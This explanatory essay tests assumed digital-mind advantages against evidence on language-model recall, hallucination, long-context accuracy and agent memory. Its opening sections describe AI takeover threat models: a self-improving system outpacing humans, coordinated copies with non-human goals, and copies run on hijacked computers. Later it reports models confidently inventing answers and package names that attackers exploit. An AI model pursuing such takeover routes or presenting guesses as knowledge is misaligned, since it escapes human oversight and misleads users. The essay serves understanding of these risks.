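# Which assumed machine advantages hold for neural network agents

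## The advantages that machines were expected to have

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Philosophers and AI researchers wrote about such minds long before anyone could build one, reasoning from the known differences between computers and brains. Computers store files exactly, work fast and copy programs in seconds. A mind made of software would presumably share some of these properties, which would give it advantages over humans even if it were no cleverer. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, a kind of software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A network may not have every strength of the computer it runs on.

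These advantages matter because arguments that AI could take control from humans rely on them. In some, a single system improves itself and gathers resources too quickly for people to react. In others, large numbers of copies of a system work together towards a goal that humans do not share.

### Three lists

The best-known list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. The list has ten items, five about hardware and five about software.

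The first expected hardware advantage is processing speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Bostrom compared them with a microprocessor running at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The second is communication speed. Signals inside the brain travel at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate at the speed of light. The third is the number of computing elements. A skull has room for somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse. The fourth is storage. Humans hold four or five chunks of information in working memory, and one estimate that Bostrom cites puts an adult brain's long-term storage at about a billion bits, or roughly 125 megabytes. Fifth, transistors are more reliable than neurons, microprocessors do not tire after a few hours, and engineers can attach millions of sensors.

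The software advantages Bostrom listed were editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing and new modules. Editability means that a program's settings are easier to vary than those of a living brain. Goal coordination means that a "copy clan" of identical programs with one goal would avoid the quarrels of human groups. Memory sharing means that copies could swap data files, whereas humans need years of schooling. The new modules would be specialised machinery for tasks such as engineering or business strategy, like the machinery humans already have for vision.

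Two years earlier, Kaj Sotala (2012) had sorted much of the same material into four categories in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He considered two kinds of digital mind: uploads, which are human minds moved into software, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which need not resemble a human mind. He defined an advantage as anything that may give such minds more "optimization power", meaning the general ability to achieve goals. He counted allies and resources as part of that ability.

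Sotala's first category is hardware, meaning faster step-by-step processing and more processing in parallel. The second is self-improvement, in which a mind might rewrite its own algorithms, design new mental modules, or change its motivation so that it never gets bored. As evidence that better algorithms are worth having, Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, about 1,000-fold from hardware and 43,000-fold from algorithms. The third category is co-operation, which covers copying, perfect co-operation between copies, clearer communication and the transfer of skills. The fourth concerns human handicaps, so it has no heading of its own in Bostrom's list. People answer an easier question than the one they face, model other minds as if they were human, and hold some beliefs because those beliefs are socially useful.

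A recent restatement comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider how AI might go from roughly median human ability to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they take to mean outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Their table has six advantages, chosen because each grows with more computing power:

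- speed of input and output
- speed of internal processing
- working memory and memorization
- substrate independence, the ability to move from one computer to another
- lossless replication, which covers what a system has experienced as well as its code
- high-bandwidth sharing of experience between copies

Genewein and colleagues do not include exact calculation or self-modification among the six advantages, although they elsewhere list recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as one of four routes to superintelligence. They also name some disadvantages, including that digital chips may need more energy than analog computation would in principle. They relay an argument by N. Lawrence that humans have to form deep abstractions because they can take in and give out information only slowly, while a machine with a faster connection to the world may never need such abstractions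 and so may never acquire them.

### Strong and weak forms

Arguments about takeover rely heavily on four premises drawn from these lists. Each has a strong form, that machines are perfect at something, and a weak form, that they are better at it than humans.

| Premise | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A machine remembers everything it has read, word for word, and loses none of it. | A machine holds more information than a person and can bring more of it out. |
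| Exact computation | A machine calculates, and follows long chains of logic, without error. | A machine makes fewer errors than a person, or makes them no more often while working much faster. |
| Self-upgrading | A machine can read and rewrite its own mind, and each improvement makes the next one easier. | People or machines can alter and test a digital mind more easily than a brain. |
| Copying | Copies are free and unlimited, know what every other copy knows, and all want the same thing. | Copying is fast and faithful, and the number of working copies depends on the hardware available. |

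These ideas tend to circulate in their strong forms, but the original texts are often more careful. On recall, Bostrom wrote that better hardware would make "larger working memories" possible, but warned that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading. On exactness, he claimed less than one might expect. He wrote that brains have to encode information redundantly because neurons are noisy, so a digital brain "might derive some efficiency gains" from reliable parts. This is a claim about engineering overhead, and it is much weaker than the claim that a machine would never make mistakes.

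Sotala was cautious about speed too. He cited Amdahl's law, under which *n* processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of its work can run in parallel. If 90% of the work runs in parallel, a thousand processors make the program about ten times faster, because the remaining 10% still has to happen one step after another. Extra hardware may therefore help a mind consider more things at once without helping it think a thousand times faster.

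Bostrom and Sotala differ most on self-upgrading. Bostrom describes editability in terms of experiments, such as trying out extra neurons in some region of a whole brain emulation (an upload, in Sotala's terms). His example doesn't require the emulated mind to run the experiment on itself. Sotala does describe a mind that directly modifies the way it thinks, but he says it must understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications are sensible. He adds that designers could build an AGI to be easy to understand and modify, though they might not. He concludes that nearly all the advantages outside hardware and copying depend on minds being sufficiently modifiable. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind might be difficult and slow, but he thinks a systematic search through related designs could still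 make progress.

Bostrom expected copies to "fill the available hardware base" but not to exceed it. Sotala wrote that a copy has no cost "other than access to the hardware" needed to run it, which is a large exception, and he also estimated how many copies a mind could run on hijacked computers. Genewein and colleagues later made an, if anything, stronger claim, that it is "trivial to create and run large numbers of copies". Creating a copy means duplicating a file, but running it takes chips and electricity for as long as it works, and they say elsewhere that larger groups of AIs need proportionally more of both.

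Despite their caution, Bostrom and Sotala also made some strong claims, subject to conditions. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronizing their databases so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour, but he noted that direct memory transfer needs a standard format and would not work between first-generation brain emulations. Sotala described minds that co-operate perfectly with no overhead, but he limited the transfer of skills to those that can be separated into modules.

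The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If a model misquotes a poem, the strong form of the recall premise is false, but the weak form may still hold, since most people could not quote the poem at all.

### What a neural network agent is

Sotala and Bostrom were describing software minds in general. The systems now in wide use are language models, and which of the expected advantages they have depends on how they work.

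A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Large models have many billions of them. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. It converts each token into a row of numbers, puts the rows through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

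Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of real text and incurs a penalty *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 only 0.11. The training program works out how the penalty would change with each weight *w* and moves that weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

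*w*(new) = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. After training on trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well, which requires a lot of knowledge about the world. Developers then train it further, for instance on human ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

No step in this process stores a fact under a label. Each update shifts a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and a single weight can play a part in many facts and skills. As a result, a network can lose earlier knowledge or abilities when it trains on something new, which is called forgetting. Self-knowledge is also limited. Genewein and colleagues suggest that perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI is that we know its full algorithmic description, its code. For a trained network, that description consists mostly of weights. Having all the weights is enough to run the network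 and copy it exactly, but not enough for anyone, including the network itself, to know which ones to change to make it better at chemistry.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights. New information from a conversation is held in the model's context, which is the text it can process at one time, including its own earlier output. Each running copy with its own context is called an instance. Thousands of instances can use the same weights without access to each other's contexts.

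Many models also write intermediate text, known as thinking or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that these "reasoning" systems became mainstream after January 2025 and did substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science. Their performance depends partly on how much computing they get during inference, so their effective ability can keep rising after initial development.

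An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file, run some code or load a web page. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next request from the longer text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent by its ability to make plans to achieve goals, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. A text predictor can do these things because it runs in the loop.

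### Three levels

An advantage can hold at the hardware level (the chips and storage), at the network level (the trained network alone) or at the agent level (the network with its tools). For example, a disk stores a book exactly. A network trained on the book has processed every word, but it retains only small changes to its weights, so it may misquote a passage when asked for one. An agent that can open the file quotes the passage correctly.

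When the network presents its misquotation as the real text, it is hallucinating, which means confidently stating something false. This can happen either because training never stored the passage in the weights (a failure of encoding) or because the passage is stored but the question doesn't retrieve it (a failure of recall).

Much of the older reasoning infers advantages of the whole mind from advantages of its hardware. Bostrom, for example, moves from ample storage to larger working memories, though he rightly says only that the hardware makes them possible. The gap between hardware and mind can be wide. A language model may get a single multiplication wrong, even though the chips running it perform billions of multiplications reliably to produce that answer.

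In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) compare brains with language models. They locate a model's memory in its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), its context window, retrieval systems and external stores. The first three belong to the network and the last two to the agent. They judge that language models are ahead of brains in experimental access, since researchers can manipulate a model's internal states directly and repeat the manipulation at will, but not in memory itself. This is good support for editability as Bostrom meant it, but it doesn't support perfect recall.

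To look something up with a tool, an agent needs access to the right file, has to search for it when the task calls for it, and has to find the passage within the limits of its context. A scholar also quotes and multiplies better with a library and a calculator, so an agent that looks things up should be compared with a person who can do the same.

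## How well a network recalls what it was trained on

Neural networks don't remember everything they have read, because training keeps only a small fraction of the text in the weights, and a network often fails to produce a fact that its weights contain. When they can't recall something, many models give a wrong answer instead of none, which makes the gaps hard to see from outside.

### How facts get into the weights

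Suppose the training text includes a sentence about the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A single pass over the sentence makes the network only slightly more likely to predict "Boardwalk" after the same opening words. These small changes to the weights add up if thousands of documents repeat the fact, but if only one document mentions it, later training on unrelated text may erase the change.

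Researchers partly understand where a network stores what it learned in training. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises research in which the feed-forward parts behave like a table of keys and values. Some weights respond to a pattern in the incoming numbers, such as one that stands for the band Oasis, and others then add numbers that make particular words more likely. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) cites work that breaks recall into steps, in which the network builds up information about the subject of the question, passes along the relation being asked about (such as first gig), and extracts the matching answer.

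A network stores facts in the same limited set of weights as everything else it learns. Learning grammar reduces prediction error on nearly every page, whereas learning a phone number reduces it in one place. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that training therefore favors structured knowledge, which can leave far less room for unstructured facts than the parameter count suggests.

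### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the total capacity of a network. They measured how much of a text a model has memorized by how many fewer bits the text takes to encode with the model than without it. A token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. For example, a token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities has a probability of 1/2,048 and takes 11 bits. If a trained network gives the right token a probability of one half, the token takes 1 bit, so the network has memorized the other 10.

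Morris and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger random datasets until the amount memorized stopped rising. They used random data because a model can predict ordinary text without having memorized it. For example, a model that completes a sum correctly may have learned to add. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. A network with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at roughly 25 million bits, and across sizes the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

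The largest network in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest with a listed capacity had 6.9 million, so applying the figure to today's leading models means extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. An earlier estimate, which Li attributes to Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), used invented facts instead of random tokens and came to about 2 bits per parameter.

Some published models have about a trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, such a model could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. At 2 bits each it could hold 250 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention, for comparison, a recent model with 8 billion parameters whose training text came to 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes on disk. By their measure, that model has room for 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in 1,900. Even a trillion-parameter model would have room for only about 6% of the same text, or a quarter of a bit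 per token. (The 7 terabytes is already a compact figure, at less than four bits a token. As plain text the corpus would take up several times as much.)

Text is repetitive, so a model that retains 6% of the bits may retain a much larger share of the facts, but it can't retain the wording. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments on real text, the networks memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity. When trained on more text than they could memorize, they retained less about individual passages and more about general patterns. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on so much text that nobody could reliably tell from a model's behaviour whether an average passage was in its training data.

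A trillion-parameter network could store about 3,600 times the billion bits that Bostrom cites for an adult human brain. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from very different methods and the network's figure is based on random tokens rather than useful memories. But even if the human estimate were a hundred times too low, the network could still store about 36 times as much.

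Li tested the link between size and knowledge with 1,400 questions about real facts, sorted into seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameter count added about the same number of percentage points to the share of correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, also reports a strong relationship between size and accuracy on its own factual questions.

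Li found that newer models were no better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a method of reasoning can be made more compact but an arbitrary fact can't. Picking out one founding year from about 500 candidates takes 9 bits however good the network is. Given a computer scientist whose papers had 10 to 50 citations, even the largest models in the study couldn't reliably name the person's subfield and one real piece of their work.

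### Facts that are stored but do not come out

Larger models would gradually solve the problem of missing facts, but that isn't the only problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model answers wrongly because the fact is absent from its weights or because it can't retrieve it. The paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, always without tools, which produced about 4.5 million answers.

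Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model receives the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. If it is right more than half the time on either task, without thinking, the fact counts as encoded. Another four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask, in different wordings, for the item that comes later in the source text (where did Oasis play its first gig?), and two ask for the earlier one (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model has to be right more than half the time on all four. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

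The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33% of them. With thinking, they still missed 11–12%. In the Gemma 3 family of open models, the share of unencoded facts fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity. That explanation now looks incomplete, at least for facts that have a Wikipedia page.

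Earlier work had described a "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't answer when the question starts from B. Calderon and colleagues found the same tendency in all but one of their models. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, nine did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the association works in both directions and that the models only have trouble producing the answer. But a model may not need a backward link to recognize the answer. Once "Oasis" is on the list, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, and check that the two match.

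Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that thinking-trained models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions need no chain of reasoning, so the extra text seems mostly to help the model reach what is already in its weights. Thinking also helped more with facts that were harder to recall directly. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20.1 points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue and recalling it by thinking about related things.

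Ruscio and Thompson looked for the same gap inside small open models, most with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In a substantial fraction of wrong answers, they could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, even though another token scored highest at the end. The model's final step scores every token, and common tokens tend to start with an advantage. When they raised the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers, it scored highest in the majority of these failures in most of the models. However, most of the full answers were still wrong, so a weak signal at the first token is only part of the explanation.

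The gap in WikiProfile depends partly on how encoding and recall are defined. Encoding requires only one success after a cue of about a hundred words, whereas recall requires four successes with no cue. Few people would pass the recall test on most of what they have read. The 95–98% figure also covers only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the share for all of a model's training data must be much lower.

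### Why models guess

A model that can't recall a fact often makes one up. In one of Li's examples, GPT-4o in May 2024 could identify a Chinese university's hacking contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites an explanation by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that models guess because test scoring rewards it. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who train for high scores will tend to produce models that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing would beat "I don't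 know" only if *p* were above 50%.

Kalai and colleagues also make a statistical argument, which Guo and Li describe. Some facts, such as phone numbers, follow no pattern, so a network can't work out the ones it never saw. If it has to answer anyway, it will make mistakes. Letting it abstain ought to remove this problem. Guo and Li asked what would happen if a network could abstain and had seen every true fact in training, but had limited storage.

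In their model, a network gives each of a vast number of plausible statements a confidence score between 0 and 1. Only a few of the statements are true, and nothing but memory distinguishes them from the rest. Guo and Li prove that, as true statements become vanishingly rare among plausible ones, the minimum memory per true statement is

KL(*μ*_K ‖ *μ*_N) bits

where *μ*_K is the distribution of scores on true statements and *μ*_N the distribution on false ones. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. In the simplest case, the network accepts every true statement and also accepts a fraction *ε* of the false ones by mistake. The formula then reduces to log₂(1/*ε*). An error rate of 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact and an error rate of 0.1% takes about 10. Each halving of the error rate costs one more bit for every fact in memory, so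 the last few errors are the most expensive. And because false statements are so numerous, a low rate can still mean many errors. If every true statement has a thousand plausible false rivals, a network with a 1% error rate accepts ten false statements for each true one.

Guo and Li show that, under the logarithmic penalty used in training, a network with too little memory does best by giving high confidence to all the true statements and equally high confidence to some false ones, rather than by forgetting some facts or being somewhat unsure about all of them. They observed the same tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models that they trained further on invented identifiers and real book numbers.

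The theorem describes an idealised network that judges statements, whereas real models write answers and can often rule out falsehoods by reasoning. It also does not make any particular hallucination unavoidable. A developer can make a model answer only when its confidence is very high, but the model will then withhold some true facts. An external store that the model can consult removes the limit on memory. Incentives and limited storage can both contribute to hallucination. Rewarding abstention should greatly reduce wrong answers if incentives matter, and should also lose some correct answers if storage matters.

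### How often models guess wrong

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience to measure knowledge and guessing separately. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. They aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no tools and are told to answer only if confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

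If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the two main measures are

net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It is easily misread as the share of all answers that are false.

In November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, and only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy and those in the public set. Most models score lower on this version, but the best ones still score far higher than the best models of 2025.

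Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46. Out of every 100 questions, the model got 68 right and 22 wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the other 10. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was 22/32, or about 69%. Of the 90 questions it answered fully, it got 22 wrong, or 24%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured similar results for the same model on the earlier questions, with 67.2% correct and a hallucination rate of 72.6%.

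Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving *c* − 0.11(100 − *c*) = 54 gives about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. The table compares these two models with GPT-5, which was one of the two most accurate models of November 2025 and answered the original questions. All entries except the published accuracies and hallucination rates are calculated from the formulas above and rounded.

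| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Claude Fable 5.1. One would expect this kind of trade-off from Guo and Li's theorem, though the two models differ in many other ways and Carbon may simply have learned fewer of these facts. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Command A+ is third at 14%. A low rate does not imply a good memory, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

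Some of the newest models still have high rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on accuracy, with Astra second. Rates range from 4% to 69% among models of the same year, so storage limits are unlikely to explain most of the guessing. How developers train their models to handle uncertainty probably matters more.

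These rates are for unusually hard questions. Jackson and colleagues tried candidate questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the test difficult, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use. A study of software packages is a better guide. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, and a model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then upload a malicious package under that name.

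In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In 2024, commercial models averaged 5.2% on the same requests and open models 21.7%, so commercial models have improved only a little. All five models had 104 invented names in common, presumably because they learned similar naming habits from similar text. Within six months, real packages had been registered under about 1% of the invented names, and one of those packages contained malware.

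Some of the models Churilov tested were small, and several ran with little or no thinking, so the best current models may do better. Still, an error in one of every 20 or 30 package mentions is a lot when a program can check each one in the registry in a second.

### Breadth without perfect recall

These networks cannot recall everything they were trained on, and better training would not change that. To hold all 7 terabytes of the example corpus, a trillion-parameter model would have to store 56 bits in each parameter. Developers commonly keep weights at 16 bits of precision or less, so the text would not fit even if the weights stored nothing else. A much larger network might have enough room, but it would still need a way to retrieve the right passage.

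The weak form holds by a wide margin. No human scores on AA-Omniscience are available, but they can be roughly estimated. If the 42 topics were equal in size, a specialist who answered every question on one topic and none on the others would score about 2%, and someone with expert knowledge of five topics would score about 12%. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68%. A specialist may still know more about a narrow field, including the work of colleagues whom few people cite, and Li's results suggest that models will be slow to learn facts of that kind. Expert-level recall across dozens of fields, even if it is patchy, still gives AI systems a considerable advantage in what they could do in the world.

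Guessing reduces the value of that breadth more than forgetting does. The specialist would presumably leave most of the other 41 topics blank, and anyone relying on the answers would know where to get help. An agent can fill a gap by opening a file or searching the web, but it has to detect the gap first. Jackson and colleagues point out that models that are poor at recognizing their own limits tend to call tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when needed.

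## What an agent remembers during and after a task

An agent that has looked something up can keep it in its context, in a file, or in its weights. The context holds text exactly, but only until the task ends or the context fills up. A file can last for years, though the agent has to find it again. Anything in the weights is available without a search, but it gets there only through training, and developers don't normally train a model while people are using it.

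### How much fits in the context

Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Bostrom put human working memory at four or five chunks. A chunk can be a digit or a familiar phrase, so chunks don't convert directly to tokens, but even if each chunk were a 20-token sentence, five would fill only one ten-thousandth of the window.

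This comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage. People move much of what they read into long-term memory as they go, so a model with a full context window is more like someone who has read a pile of documents and still has them on the desk. The comparison also assumes the model can use everything in the window.

A model finds things in its context through attention. For each token it processes, it scores the earlier positions in the text and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose that one relevant position scores *s* points higher than each of *n* irrelevant ones. Its share is then

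e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n*)

With *s* = 10, the relevant position gets 69% of the attention among 10,000 irrelevant positions, but only 2% among a million. Its score would have to be 4.6 points higher to keep the share at 69%. Real models make many such comparisons in every layer and can learn to separate scores sharply, so the dilution is usually milder. But irrelevant text still competes with relevant text for attention, and a long context contains more of it.

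### How accuracy falls as the context fills

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 6,438 tasks, most of them at set lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding a particular passage, working out a total from scattered facts, answering questions, understanding code, and learning to label new items from examples in the text. The paper averaged each model's performance over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and then over lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%.

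The losses depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding passages fell from 85 to 50, but it still scored 98 at learning from labelled examples. Scores generally fell less on code tasks than on retrieval. The averages include the shorter texts, so accuracy at a full million tokens is probably lower than the averages. However, Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of texts that were too long for a model, so some of the loss comes from text the model never received. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but its context window held only 256,000 tokens, according to the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026).

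Retrieval has improved quickly since then. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* listed scores of 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at lengths near a million tokens. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.3% for the new model on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, and 100% on texts half as long.

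Working something out from a long text is still harder than finding a passage in it. The GraphWalks test gives a model a long list of links between points. Agentpedia, a website that covers model releases, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5. At a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding which points link directly to a given one, but 79.4 at following links outward from a starting point. It scored 91.1 on the second task at 256,000 tokens.

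Weaker models also invent more as the text gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. One model lost no accuracy, so the decline isn't inevitable at these lengths.

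Memory errors can start long before the context window is full. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, which processed 400 short records one after another and had to flag any code it had already seen. The text never filled more than 60% of the window. In the first 200 steps, the model wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes. In the last 200, it wrongly flagged 39 of 3,740, and it missed a quarter of the codes that had last appeared 150 steps earlier. Few people could do this task without keeping a list, so the result is evidence against the claim that agents have perfect memory, but hardly against the claim that their memory is better than a human's.

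Developers can train a model for a longer window, but this may make it worse at short texts. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares long-window and short-window versions of two open model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

Other designs may avoid some of the decline. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that attends only to selected parts of its memory. Its score for answering questions fell by 8.8% as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens, while the score of a standard model of the kind it was based on had collapsed by the time the memory reached 512,000 tokens. Because the model selects the relevant parts first, much as a search engine does, its memory is partway between a context and a searchable file.

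### What a summary leaves out

A long task can produce more text than any context window can hold. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues with the summary in place of the full record. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. An agent that has lost this detail may try the same repair again.

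The losses add up, because each new summary draws on the previous one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 59% chance of surviving five. The model also has to select what to keep before it is clear which details will be needed later.

GPT-6 Astra launched with an experimental option in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that lets the model carry notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. The model can therefore recover a test result that it never wrote down. OpenAI planned to make this option the default within weeks.

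### Notes and files

External memory usually works in three steps. When a session ends, the agent or the program around it saves a record to a store, such as the full transcript or a few short notes. In the next session, the program searches the store for entries that match the current task. It then adds the best matches to the context, and the model reads them along with everything else. Some systems search for shared keywords. Others convert the query and each entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's.

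The disk keeps every entry exactly, but the agent can still make mistakes when it writes, searches for or uses a note. Suppose it buys a television for a customer on Monday and has to choose a stand on Friday. Monday's note may record the purchase but not the television's size. Even if the size is there, a search for "stand" may not find a note about a television. If the search does find the note, the model may fail to use it or may rely on an older one about a television that the customer has since returned.

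When the model does receive the right entry, it can help a great deal. Serval also had the model keep a running count of the records. When irrelevant text came before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In a follow-up with the same kind of distraction, it made no counting errors in 20 runs when an exact reminder of the count came before each record, but lost count in 15 of 20 runs without one. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, whereas notes an agent writes for itself may be wrong.

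*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory over linked sessions. Its 701 tasks average about seven parts each, and later parts depend on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that have to be compatible. In the travel tasks, it plans a trip for one person and then fits in others, who may ask to have dinner with another traveller on the second day or to stay in a better-rated hotel than that traveller's. The remaining tasks involve either web searches with a growing list of conditions or chains of results from mathematics and physics papers.

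The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved with four kinds of memory.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Search by meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| Short extracted notes (Mem0) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 |

External memory helped most with web searches, where one part of a task could produce more than 120,000 tokens. Elsewhere it made little difference or did some harm. There were only 20 physics tasks, though, so a ten-point difference there is two tasks. He et al. suggest that notes often arrive compressed or out of order, and that nobody trained the model to work with these memory systems. They found that the agent sometimes failed to keep the information and sometimes had it but didn't use it.

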